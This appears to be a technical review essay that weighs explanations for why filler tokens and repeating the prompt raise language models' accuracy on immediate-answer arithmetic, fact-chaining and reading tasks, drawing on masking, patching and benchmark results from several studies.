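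Very long filler reduced accuracy in most of the models. In Jang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79% on the science test to 26% with 2,048 spaces, about what guessing would give. Averaging can't explain this drop, because averaging poor estimates shouldn't destroy answers that the model already had, though it could produce a gradual decline if later tokens mostly repeated earlier errors. A simpler explanation is that such long runs of spaces were rare in training and interfered with the models' processing of the question. If so, the milder declines in the Claude models may also be unrelated to how filler helps.

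### Why arithmetic gains most

Opus 4.5 started at nearly the same score on both of Greenblatt's datasets. With filler, it corrected about 30% of its wrong answers on the arithmetic problems, but only about 16% of those on the competition problems.

One reason may be that a competition problem requires choosing the right method as well as calculating correctly, and filler might help only with the calculation. Greenblatt thought his maths results were consistent with filler helping only with arithmetic. Even when a human would find another part of the problem harder, a model that has to answer immediately may fail at the arithmetic. The results on chains of facts show that filler can help with more than arithmetic, since finding the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death requires recalling two facts and no calculation.

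Averaging would suit arithmetic if models make small numerical errors, but it matters when the model averages. In the example above, the model has to multiply −35 by 23 to get −805, divide by 30 and round down to −27, and then multiply by −68. Any product from −810 to −781 also rounds to −27, so a small error there may do no harm. But if the model gets −815, it rounds to −28 and the final answer is off by 68. If only some positions make this error, averaging their final answers would mix 2,034 with 2,102 and give a wrong number. Averaging the estimates of −805 before the division could remove the error, but the model would have to do this early enough to leave layers for the remaining steps. A vote on the final answer would avoid the mixing, but the model would have to finish every attempt first.

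Dividing the computation across positions would also work for these expressions. The model can work out 77 − −56 at one position while it multiplies −35 by 23 at another, because neither result depends on the other. It can also split the multiplication, since 35 × 23 is 30 × 23 plus 5 × 23. Greenblatt's scores record only whether each answer was right, so we can't tell from them whether the wrong answers were near misses, which would support averaging as the explanation, or came from one missing or mistaken part.

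## Why repeating the problem may help for another reason

Repeating a problem adds positions, as filler does, but it also gets around a limitation of causal masking. In one of Greenblatt's competition problems, two marbles are drawn without replacement from a bag of red and blue marbles. The chance that both are red is 1/5, as is the chance that both are blue, and the task is to find how many marbles are in the bag. The two chances are equal, so the bag must hold as many red marbles as blue ones (three of each).

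At the first "1/5", the model can't use this symmetry because the second "1/5" comes later. In a second copy of the problem, the first "1/5" can attend to the whole first copy, including the second "1/5" and the final question. A commenter on *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* used this problem to suggest that repetition lets a model "effectively attend forward".

The answer position can attend to every word even with only one copy. But the model computes each word's vectors without using the words after it. If those vectors don't already contain the comparison, the answer position has to make it in the remaining layers. A second copy can make the comparison earlier, so accuracy could rise even if the model attempts the problem only once. We can call this the *second-copy effect*.

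### Evidence from inside the model

*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) tested whether early words in a second copy pick up information from later in the text. It used text embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning so that software can compare texts. Given one copy of either "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" or "She loves summer for the warm evenings", a causally masked model produces the same vectors for "She loves summer".

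The team gave Mistral-7B, an open model, pairs of sentences like these, with each sentence written twice. They then averaged only the vectors for the shared opening words in each second copy. These averages were typically more alike when the sentences had similar endings, so those vectors must have carried information about the endings.

On a range of embedding tasks, using the second copy raised the average score from 45.9 to 55.1. Further training for the task reduced the advantage to 0.7 points. Removing the causal mask before that training improved the score by only 0.25 points, although it lets every word attend to every other. Either the model didn't fully adapt to the new attention pattern, or repetition also helps in some other way.

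Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how much accuracy models lose when attention is blocked. They gave 21 small open models multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models got 69% right when the passage came first and 55% when it came last, about the same as with no passage. When the passage comes last, the causal mask stops the answer options from attending to it. The order made almost no difference to BERT and similar models, which have no causal mask.

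Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8 of the 15 lost points. Ok and Lee also copied the options' vectors from a passage-first run into the passage-last run, which recovered 6 points. Copying added no positions, so averaging over extra positions can't explain this gain. When they blocked the options from attending to the passage in the passage-first version, accuracy fell to 42%. That is well below the passage-last score, so the block probably disrupted more than access to the passage.

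### Gains from repeating the whole prompt

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and told them not to reason. They ran the tests in February and March 2025, on models that are now old. Repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. Their threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only three or four significant improvements and about as many significant reductions.

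The largest reported gain was on a task designed to suit repetition. The prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21.33% right with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two. The names come before the question, so nothing marks the 25th name as important when the model first processes it. When the model processes that name again in the second copy, it can attend to the question at the end of the first.

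Multiple-choice tests showed the same pattern. Repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question than when they came after it. The second-copy effect predicts this difference, but averaging doesn't obviously explain it.

Leviathan and his colleagues also padded the prompt with dots to the same length as the repeated version, which didn't improve accuracy. They concluded that the gain came from repeating the prompt, not from making it longer. This seems right for these models, but we can't infer much from it about models that can use filler. GPT-4o, one of the models they tested, also gained nothing from filler in Greenblatt's tests.

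With step-by-step prompting, repeating the problem produced five wins, one loss and 22 ties. Models often start their written reasoning by restating the question, which already gives them a second copy.

### Weaker and null results

*Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) had found similar gains in older models. Repeating the question raised the GSM8K accuracy of OpenAI's davinci-003 from 19% to 25% when the model wasn't prompted to reason step by step. In Llama 2, words in the second copy clearly attended to words in the first copy that come after them in the question.

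Repeating the question after the phrase "Read the question again:" raised ChatGPT's score on GSM8K from 77.8% to 79.5%, but repeating it without the phrase raised the score only to 78.1%. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the instruction. ChatGPT often wrote out its reasoning on such problems anyway, so this isn't a test of immediate answers. Accuracy peaked at two or three readings and then fell.

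*Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) tested five models on three reading datasets and found no significant gain from asking a question three or five times. In the main set-up, only the question was repeated. It came after the passage, so the first copy could already attend to the whole passage and a second copy had little to add.

Another version put the question both before and after the passage, so that the passage's tokens could attend to the question. The second-copy effect predicts a gain here, but the team found none. They could have missed a small gain, because they used only 500 questions per dataset and the better models were already right 97 to 99% of the time on one dataset.

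### What the third and later copies add

Greenblatt's arithmetic results suggest that adding more than one extra copy of the question helps further. It isn't obvious why, if one extra copy already gives every word access to the whole question. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Copies | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2 | 42.9 | 34.7 | 28.0 |
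| 2 | 55.1 | 49.9 | 41.1 | 33.8 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 52.4 | 42.1 | 36.1 |
| 5 | 59.9 | 53.8 | 42.1 | 36.9 |
| 10 | 60.4 | 54.7 | 42.8 | 36.4 |
| 20 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 42.3 | 35.8 |
| 40 | 59.9 | 54.2 | 41.5 | 35.4 |

The second copy provides between 59% and 79% of each model's largest gain. But Opus 4.5 gains another 5.3 points between two and ten copies. These scores appear to cover all 3,000 arithmetic problems, so a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

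We can use the rounding model to check whether averaging fits this curve. If each copy holds one estimate and there is no second-copy effect, an error correlation of 0.47 matches Opus 4.5's scores with one and ten copies. The second copy might instead produce a better estimate because it can attend to the whole problem, with each later copy adding another estimate of that quality. In that case, a correlation of 0.77 matches the scores with two and ten copies.

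| Copies | Measured | Averaging only | Second-copy effect plus averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.1 | 52.7 | 55.1 (fitted) |
| 3 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 57.9 |
| 5 | 59.9 | 58.2 | 59.5 |
| 10 | 60.4 | 60.4 (fitted) | 60.4 (fitted) |
| 40 | 59.9 | 62.3 | 61.0 |

The curve predicted by averaging alone rises too slowly at first and too much at the end. The combination fits better, but it has an extra adjustable number, and any process with diminishing returns, of which there are several, could produce a similar curve.

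Repeating the problem may also help because access to the whole question keeps improving after the second copy. Early words in the second copy can attend to later words in the first, but the early words in the first copy could attend only to what came before them. A third copy can attend to the second, whose vectors can all draw on the whole question. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a causally masked transformer can exactly reproduce an unmasked one of the same depth, but their construction needs a block of padding as long as the input for every layer, with each block attending to the one before it. By this standard, two copies are far from full two-way attention.

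Repeating the problem could also help when its steps are in the wrong order. *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models answer multi-step questions worse when the supporting documents are in an unhelpful order, and proposed repeating the context to fix this. If a model needs three documents in the order A, B, C but the prompt gives them as C, B, A, it can use A from the first copy, B from the second and C from the third. English also often puts steps in reverse. For example, Greenblatt's question about Euler's age at death mentions the element before the age.

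This could explain why a few extra copies help with chains of facts. But Greenblatt found that some models kept improving on such questions up to 20 copies, which this can't explain because the chains had only a few steps.

Extra copies could also let the model work on different parts of an expression at different positions. Filler could do the same, so comparing the two helps separate the benefit of extra positions from the benefit of repeating the problem. On the same 600 arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5 reached 59.8% with ten copies and 58.7% with a count to 100 as filler. For this model, extra positions seem to help almost as much when they don't contain the problem.

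Other models gain much more from repeating the problem than from filler. GPT-5.2 rose from 25.0% to 33.3% on arithmetic with ten copies of the problem, but only to 26.2% with filler. Qwen3-235B, an open model, rose from 31.6% to 35.8% on the competition problems with five copies, and to 32.7% with filler. The second-copy effect is a natural explanation for the gains from repetition. It may also contribute to the filler gains in Opus 4.5, because filler positions can attend to the whole question too. The commenter who discussed the marbles suggested that models sometimes copy information from the problem onto filler tokens, which would then work much like a second reading.

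### Stronger attention to the question

More copies might also help by drawing more attention to the problem. Suppose one copy receives 40% of an attention head's weight. If each new copy matches the query equally well and the rest of the prompt stays the same, two copies receive 57%, five receive 77% and ten receive 87%. This curve flattens much like Greenblatt's, but this explanation doesn't require the copies to have different errors.

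*When More Becomes Less* (2026) measured last-layer attention to blocks of repeated words in four models. Total attention to the block grew with the number of repeats in three models and stayed roughly flat in the fourth. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) proposes a similar effect in reasoning models, which often restate part of the prompt before they solve it. Neither finding shows that the extra attention improves arithmetic.

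Repeating the question can also put it closer to the answer. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. When the question came before the image, hundreds of image tokens separated it from the answer, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27% on a demanding test. Repeating the question after the image raised the score to 35%. A short cue in the same place raised it only to 29%, and padding didn't help.

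The team also blocked attention from the answer position to the question. This lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when the question came last and had no effect when it came first, so the model had been reading the question directly only when it was nearby. Distance can't explain Greenblatt's gains, though, because a single copy of his problem already comes just before the answer.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

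The most direct control is to remove the second-copy effect by blocking attention from the second copy to the first, while letting the answer position read both. But the errors from two identically worded copies would then be nearly the same, so we would expect little gain even if the model averages across them. Researchers should therefore reword the second copy. Any remaining gain would have to come from the extra positions or from stronger attention to the problem.

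To test the opposite case, researchers could put the first copy's numbers and operators in random order. The model then couldn't estimate the answer from that copy, but early words in the second copy could still attend to all the numbers. If repetition still helped, that would favour the second-copy effect over averaging. Researchers could also let the third and later copies each attend only to the first copy, so that they get no better information about the problem than the second copy does.

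None of these studies ran these controls on repeated maths problems, although Baherwani and colleagues blocked attention in a similar way with filler. Leviathan and his colleagues suggested a related experiment for future work, in which only the second copy is kept in the KV cache. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) included this as a baseline in *PARTREP*. They had Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, process both copies, then deleted the first from the cache. Average accuracy on seven tests was 66.9% with one copy, 68.5% with two, and 64.4% after the deletion.

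If only the second copy's better-informed vectors mattered, deleting the first copy should have preserved the gain. It mostly did on medical exam questions, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87% to 77%. The answer may therefore use both copies, as averaging would require. But average accuracy was lower than with one ordinary copy, so the deletion probably also disrupted the model in some other way. The model could also write out its reasoning before answering, so the result is less relevant to immediate answers.

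Widjaja's team also repeated only the 15% of tokens that a small add-on network scored as hardest to predict. This gave 68.3%, nearly the full gain. In a separate comparison on science questions, repeating the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped much less, so the choice of tokens mattered for this model.

Images partly test whether repetition helps without the causal mask. In Gemma-3-27B, positions within an image attend to each other in both directions, so a second copy of the image should add little. Abhinandan's team compared prompts that repeated only the question with prompts that also repeated the image. Repeating the image raised Gemma's score by only 0.2 points on one test but by 6.5 points on Winoground, which tests matching captions to images. Some of the larger gain may come from prompt order, because the prompt with two images started with an image and the other started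 with the question.

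## Checking whether the gain comes from work on the question

Repeating a problem puts the question into the extra positions, but filler positions can get it only through attention. Averaging requires each filler position to estimate the answer, which it can't do without attending to the question. So if filler helps just as much when it can't attend to the question, the gain must come from something other than averaging.

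Researchers can prevent filler from attending to the question by placing it before the question, since causal masking blocks attention to later tokens. They can also leave the filler where it is and block its attention to earlier text, which changes less about the prompt. Comparing different fillers of equal length is less direct, but it shows whether anything besides the number of extra positions matters. Baherwani and colleagues ran all three checks.

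### Three tasks and thirteen models

Their first task is to multiply two four-digit numbers. Most models got over 90% of three-digit products right without written reasoning, and five-digit products were too hard. The second task is nested arithmetic with five to seven operations, much like Greenblatt's. The third is to read a short piece of code and count the different variables it assigns values to. Each task uses the same 1,000 problems with and without filler.

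Most models got nearly all the code problems right, so the comparison of thirteen models covers only the other two tasks. The prompt contained ten examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100. The table shows the percentage of right answers without and with filler.

| Model | Multiplication | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8 → 81.8 | 45.8 → 57.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6 → 77.9 | 34.5 → 32.7 |
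| Claude Opus 4.6* | 65.7 → 72.8 | 61.7 → 91.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0 → 82.7 | 13.6 → 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 → 65.8 | 31.5 → 40.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5 → 35.8 | 12.4 → 12.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0 → 95.1 | 23.4 → 22.8 |
| GPT-5.5* | 98.5 → 100.0 | 99.8 → 99.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 → 97.0 | 51.0 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3 → 99.2 | 18.9 → 16.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6 → 69.2 | 11.0 → 9.7 |
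| GPT-5.2* | 33.2 → 30.9 | 23.2 → 26.2 |
| GLM-5 | 42.2 → 39.2 | 11.9 → 13.4 |

\* Users can't start these models' replies, and the team discarded any output that contained written reasoning.

The largest gain in the table, 30 points for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is the least reliable, because the score with filler covers only the few problems the model answered without reasoning aloud.

The other gains don't just follow ability. Without filler, DeepSeek V3.2 did slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 on arithmetic, but only Sonnet improved with filler. DeepSeek can benefit from filler, since it gained seven points on multiplication. Kimi K2.5 also gained nothing on arithmetic, although Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised its score on systems of equations from 31% to 46%. One possible reason is that nested arithmetic needs more sequential steps, so the work at the filler positions doesn't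 finish in time to help. That would limit both averaging and divided computation.

### Filler before the question

To test placement, Baherwani and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 a filler that repeated the word "pause".

| Filler | Multiplication | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| After the question | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| Before the question | 73.4% | 44.2% |
| After the question, written by the model | 82.0% | 53.5% |

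Filler before the question made no detectable difference, given a standard error of about 1.5 points on each score. This agrees with what Brauer's team found in open models. The result rules out the idea that any extra text in the prompt improves accuracy. Averaging and divided computation both predict this result.

However, moving the filler before the question both prevents the filler tokens from attending to the question and removes them from between the question and the answer. If filler helps by changing the distance between the question and the answer, or by making it clearer that a bare number should come next, that benefit could disappear too. The placement test is therefore good evidence that filler has to follow the question, but weaker evidence that the filler tokens have to attend to it.

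### Different filler of equal length

Comparisons between fillers can mislead if the fillers have different numbers of tokens. When Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler before solving systems of equations, Brauer and colleagues measured 39% accuracy with 25 dots and 46% with a count to 25. But counting to 25 takes more tokens than writing 25 dots, so the count may have helped more only because it was longer.

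Baherwani and colleagues avoided this by adjusting 17 types of filler to about the same length in tokens for each model. Six were number sequences: counting, Fibonacci numbers, primes, squares, digits of pi and random numbers. The others were animals, fruits, colours, US states, number words, the alphabet, the NATO alphabet, lorem ipsum, random tokens, repeated ellipses and the repeated word "pause".

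In Qwen3-235B, the best type of filler for multiplication depended on whether the prompt contained examples. Without examples, random numbers and digits of pi were among the most harmful types. With five or ten examples, the types that had done worst became the best. Averaging doesn't explain this reversal. The type of filler could change how similar the errors are across the hidden computations, but there is no obvious reason why adding examples would reverse the ranking.

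A simpler explanation is that without examples, nothing in the prompt shows how an answer should follow a hundred random digits. With 100 filler tokens, the standard deviation across the 17 filler types was 5.2 points without examples and only 1.2 points with ten, which fits this explanation. The differences with ten examples are small enough that part of the new ranking may be chance. At another filler length, all 17 types helped when there were ten examples, by an average of 2.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.5. This suggests that extra positions matter more than their contents, at least once the model has seen the format.

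The effect also depended on the task. No type improved Qwen3-235B's nested arithmetic, but all 17 improved its variable counting. Opus 4.5 was less sensitive. Almost every type helped it and none lowered its accuracy, though random tokens helped with arithmetic but not multiplication.

The Opus results also allow a better test of averaging's prediction that varied filler helps more than identical filler. On arithmetic, Opus scored 57.0% after counting and 52.5% after "pause". In the rounding model, averaging could explain these scores if the error correlation was 0.60 for counting and 0.73 for "pause". This modestly supports averaging, but the count took about 200 tokens and the other filler may have been shorter. On multiplication, where averaging makes the same prediction, counting was only about one point better.

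The results with scrambled filler are harder to reconcile with simple averaging. When DeepSeek V3 added a number to one recalled fact, Brauer and colleagues found that dots, counting and the alphabet all raised accuracy from 54% to about 72%. Scrambling the numbers or letters reduced that gain by about ten points. A scrambled count has the same tokens as an ordered one, so it offers as many positions and as much variety. One possibility is that the network also predicts the next filler token at each position, and an unpredictable sequence interferes with its work on the question.

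Prior training on the filler token seems to matter in smaller models too. Jang and colleagues found that more than 64 padding tokens severely reduced accuracy in every model they compared except Llama-3.1-8B. Llama has no dedicated padding token, so they used its end-of-text marker, which had appeared throughout its training.

### When filler breaks the answer format

Filler changed Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy far more than any other model's. Baherwani and colleagues ran it on their own servers with ten examples and about 100 filler tokens. It got 90.6% of the multiplications right without filler. Fibonacci numbers, ellipses and digits of pi each added between one and two points. Primes and squares lowered the score by about 10 points, and the alphabet and random numbers by about 16. The score fell to 12% with "pause" and to zero with animals, fruits or the NATO alphabet.

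The model could still multiply, but it had stopped giving short answers and was writing very long outputs instead. When the team mixed animal names into the Fibonacci numbers, 25% animal names was enough to make the outputs so long that the server timed out. The collapse therefore shows that filler can change the kind of text a model produces, but it doesn't show what the filler positions compute.

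The same problem can occur on a smaller scale and in the other direction. If filler makes a model more likely to reply with a bare number, its score rises even though its calculations are no better. This risk is greatest when the prompt contains no examples and the model has only the instructions to follow.

The position of the answer cue also affects the format of the output. Jang and colleagues found that filler lowered maths scores when it came after "Answer:" rather than before it, because a model tends to continue a long row of filler it has just read. Researchers can detect such effects by reporting how many outputs contain an answer of the right kind and by measuring the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

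The set-up used to run a model can affect its score as much as filler does. Baherwani's team also tested Qwen3.5-397B through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host models. Without filler, it scored 99.3% on the same multiplications, nearly nine points higher than on the team's own servers. Scores can therefore be compared safely only within the same set-up.

### Blocking the filler's attention to the question

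The most precise test keeps the filler and changes only which text it can attend to. Baherwani and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3-235B on multiplication, using counting as filler and no examples. Filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler from attending to any earlier text, accuracy was still 60.7%.

This mask makes the vectors at the filler positions the same for 1,234 × 5,678 as for any other product of the same length. An estimate of the answer has to change with the question, so these positions can't hold estimates. The gain in the masked run therefore can't come from averaging estimates across them. It also can't come from dividing the computation among them, because they have no access to the numbers being multiplied.

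The gain probably has the same source in both runs. If the model averaged estimates in the ordinary run and benefited from something else in the masked run, the two mechanisms would have to produce almost the same gain by coincidence. That is even less likely because the probabilities also rose by similar amounts. Filler raised the average log-probability of the right answer by 0.630 without the mask and by 0.641 with it, making the right answer nearly twice as probable in both cases.

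A gain of 3.6 points on 1,000 problems is not very large, but the team found the same pattern in two other comparisons.

| Setting | No filler | Filler | Filler blocked from all earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, no examples | 57.3% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| Counting, no examples (second comparison) | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| Random numbers, ten examples | 64.3% | 66.4% | 68.4% |

The first two rows have very different baselines, so their set-ups must have differed. In each row, however, the gain remained when the filler was blocked from the question. The last row suggests that this also holds for prompts with examples, although the gain there was only about two points.

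The team also tried narrower masks, each of which blocked the filler tokens' attention to just one part of the prompt: the question, the examples, the system prompt (the general instructions at the start) or the other filler tokens. When the prompt had no examples, blocking attention within the filler reduced accuracy most, by 2.7 points, so the team suggested that the filler tokens build on each other. This evidence is weak. The score with unblocked filler varied from 47.2% to 50.8% between comparisons, although that condition was nominally the same each time, so a drop of 2.7 points could easily be noise.

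Blocking only the question is also an incomplete test, because the filler can still attend to tokens between the question and the filler, such as the marker that ends the user's turn. These tokens may have picked up information from the question in earlier layers. Only the mask on all earlier text keeps the filler from getting that information indirectly.

The remaining gain must come from something that filler does regardless of the question. The team suggests that filler redistributes attention or has an effect through position. The answer position still attends partly to the filler, which adds roughly the same vector to its calculation for every problem and leaves less attention for everything else. The filler also moves the answer farther from the question. Researchers could test the effect of distance by skipping position numbers instead of adding tokens. When the prompt has no examples,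 the gain could also come from the change in format.

### Why one model doesn't settle the matter

Qwen3-235B is an unusual choice for testing what causes filler gains, because it normally gains so little from filler. Counting didn't improve it in the comparison of thirteen models or in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, and even reinforcement learning didn't give it a lasting advantage from filler. A small effect that doesn't depend on the question could easily account for everything filler does in this model but explain little of the ten-point gain in Opus 4.5.

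Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights, so outside researchers can't block attention in Opus 4.5. The placement test is the best available substitute, and its result is consistent with the gain coming from work on the question.

The evidence is more direct for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Brauer and colleagues copied the filler's part of the KV cache from one question to another and found that the output shifted towards the first question's answer. Copying the cache would have changed nothing if the filler's vectors were the same for every question, so the filler positions in these models must hold something specific to the question.

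The transplants don't show how much of the accuracy gain depends on that content, but a masking test could. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. If accuracy still reached 40% when the filler was blocked from attending to all earlier text, about nine of those thirty points would come from a general effect, and averaging or divided computation could explain at most the other twenty-one. Neither team ran this test on DeepSeek.

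### The order of the filler and the layers that use it

Baherwani and colleagues also tested which parts of the filler matter, using Qwen3-235B on the code task. Animal names helped a lot there and Fibonacci numbers only a little, so they combined the two. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers gave most of the benefit of animal names alone. Putting the Fibonacci numbers first did worse than using Fibonacci numbers alone.

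If the answer position simply averaged a hundred estimates, half of them better than the others, their order shouldn't matter much. Order could still matter with averaging because, under causal masking, Fibonacci tokens that come second can attend to the animal names and may improve their own estimates. It could also matter if the computation were divided, with early positions supplying results to later ones. It's less clear why putting the Fibonacci numbers first should be worse than using only Fibonacci numbers. Mixing the two may itself have been disruptive, as scrambled filler was in DeepSeek V3.

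To find out at which layers the filler matters, the team used activation patching. They copied the vectors at all the filler positions from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, patching one of the model's 94 layers at a time. A recovery of 100% means that accuracy rose to the level for animal names.

| Layer | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
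| Recovery | 95% | 93% | 111% | 114% | 79% | 54% | 40% | −13% | −7% | −6% |

Patching at layer 0 is nearly the same as swapping the filler tokens themselves, so high recovery there is expected and is only weak evidence for the team's conclusion that the benefit arises in the early layers. The layers where recovery falls are more informative. A patch at layer 50, for example, can't change what the answer position has already read from the filler in lower layers. Since recovery falls between layers 30 and 70, later positions probably read most of what they need from the filler in that range.

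This timing is consistent with averaging, which needs the estimates to be ready some layers before the end, but it is equally consistent with any other use of the filler. The patch changes the type of filler but keeps the question the same, so it can't show whether the useful content depends on the question. The team points out that the early vectors may steer later processing without containing any part of the solution. A probe could read the answer better from animal names than from Fibonacci numbers, but the model may not use that information.

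Patching a single position recovered almost nothing. Averaging would explain this, because one estimate among a hundred makes little difference, but so would a general effect that builds up over the whole filler. The masking tests can't distinguish these explanations here because they covered multiplication and not the code task.

### Similar gains without extra positions

Averaging across positions can't be the cause of a gain if a model can get the same gain without extra positions. Zeru Shi and colleagues report such a case in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*. They placed a row of meaningless tokens, such as slashes, between the system prompt and the question, and let the models write out their reasoning. All six models improved, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on 500 problems from the MATH dataset and by 0.2 to 5.2 points on the 2024 AIME contest, which has only 30 problems.

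The slashes come before the question, so they can't hold any information about it. They can only change how the model processes the words that follow. The team traced this to the first layer, where each word of the question gives some of its attention to the slashes. Attention weights add up to one, so the output for that word becomes

new output = λ × old output + b

where λ is the share of attention that stays on the original text and b is what the slashes contribute. If the slashes take 20% of the attention, λ is 0.8, and b is 0.2 times the average of their values. Since the slashes are identical, their values are nearly identical too, and b points in almost the same direction however many there are.

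The result then passes to the MLP, where the team measured the activations, the values that control how strongly different features contribute. With slashes in the prompt, fewer activations were close to zero and more were large. Digits, mathematical operators and conjunctions normally have the most activations near zero, so the team thinks the shift strengthens the words that matter most for reasoning.

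They also derive that the variance of the activations should rise, but this argument is less convincing than the measurement because they treat b as random noise with a mean of zero. Identical slashes should push every word in roughly the same direction, and a constant push adds no variance.

To test the explanation, the team changed the activations directly. Their method, the Activation Redistribution Module (ARM), moves values near zero in the first layer's MLP away from zero by a random amount, keeping their sign. It adds no tokens and needs no training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two models on which they compared ARM with meaningless tokens.

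| Model and test | Unchanged | Meaningless tokens | ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 72.4 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME | 23.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 43.0 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 11.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

ARM's gains were about as large as those from the tokens, so extra positions aren't necessary for this kind of improvement. The gains are small, however. One point on the MATH test is five problems, and one AIME problem is worth more than three points. The researcher must also choose ARM's settings, and poor choices reduced accuracy on MATH, so some of the gain could come from settings that happened to suit the test.

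This explanation doesn't easily apply to filler before an immediate answer. Shi's team saw gains only when the tokens came before the question, but filler there didn't help Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek V3. When the slashes came at the end of the prompt, accuracy fell to zero because the models just repeated them. Causal masking also prevents filler after the question from changing the question's vectors, so any such shift could affect only the answer cue and the answer. A shift there might contribute to the gain that survived masking in Qwen3-235B, but ARM didn't test this.

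The two effects also respond differently to length and variety. In Shi's models, accuracy dropped sharply as the number of inserted tokens rose towards 70, whereas the Claude models still gained from a count to 1,000. Repeating the word "he" 55 times helped Shi's models, but a random sentence did not, and the team attributes this to the differences between the sentence's words. An activation shift should therefore work better with uniform filler, and averaging with varied filler. Lorem ipsum raised Opus 4.5's competition score as much as counting did, and counting helped its arithmetic more than a repeated word did, so an activation shift is unlikely to explain most of Opus 4.5's gain.

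## Reading and swapping what each filler position holds

Scores can show that filler helps, but not what the filler positions hold. In *Reading Between the Dots* (July 2026), Brauer and colleagues read numbers and names out of the filler positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. In DeepSeek V3, they also moved the stored contents from one question to another to see whether the answer changed with them.

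### Four tasks with a known intermediate value

The team chose tasks that require an intermediate value researchers can name in advance. For example, to add 93 to Mozart's age at death, the model must first retrieve that age, 35. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without filler and with the best filler length.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128) | 54 → 72 | – |
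| Two recalled facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6 = 80) | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| A letter of a recalled name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India (Chandigarh, so H) | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21; what is 2cad − 29? (129) | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

The real systems of equations define five variables, some of which don't affect the answer, and Kimi K2 got slightly easier systems. For the first task, the team kept only facts that the model could state at least three times out of four when asked about each one separately, so missing knowledge probably explains few of its mistakes. Choosing the best length raises the scores slightly, but on the equations every length gave a significant gain.

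An earlier conference abstract by Brauer and colleagues covers only the first three tasks, in which the intermediate value comes from memory. The equations test whether filler positions can also hold a value the model has to calculate. Results for other models were mixed. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot trained to reason in writing, improved from 39% to 48% on two recalled facts, while Qwen 3 480B improved by four points on the letter task and did not improve on addition.

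The sizes of the gains don't fit well with the simplest version of divided computation. Adding two recalled atomic numbers is the most obviously parallel task, since neither number depends on the other, yet DeepSeek V3 gained only three points on it. It gained thirty on the equations, which form a chain, 50 → 100 → 79 → 158 → 129, where each value after the first depends on the one before. Perhaps recalling the atomic numbers was not the hard part of the first task. In the second, the model may also save layers by looking up several definitions at once.

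### Why other tests of DeepSeek V3 found little

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT)*, Greenblatt found almost no benefit for DeepSeek V3. Its score rose from 16.7% to 18.0% on nested arithmetic (p = 0.34) and from 28.2% to 30.4% on competition problems (p = 0.03). Baherwani and colleagues tested a later version, V3.2, which gained on multiplication but not on nested arithmetic.

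Chance can explain part of the conflict. Greenblatt's p-value for arithmetic implies a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of one point to a gain of four. That range includes the three points that DeepSeek V3 gained on two recalled facts, but not gains of 18 or 30 points, so the rest of the difference must come from the tasks or the prompts.

One difference is the difficulty of each step. In the equations, the model multiplies only by 2 or 3 and then adds or subtracts at most 50. Greenblatt's example expression has a chain of five steps that includes −35 × 23 and −27 × −68. The result for V3.2 suggests that filler can help with one hard multiplication, but a model that needs most of its layers for one product has few left for the next. This explanation is a guess, which researchers could test by gradually raising the multipliers in the equations.

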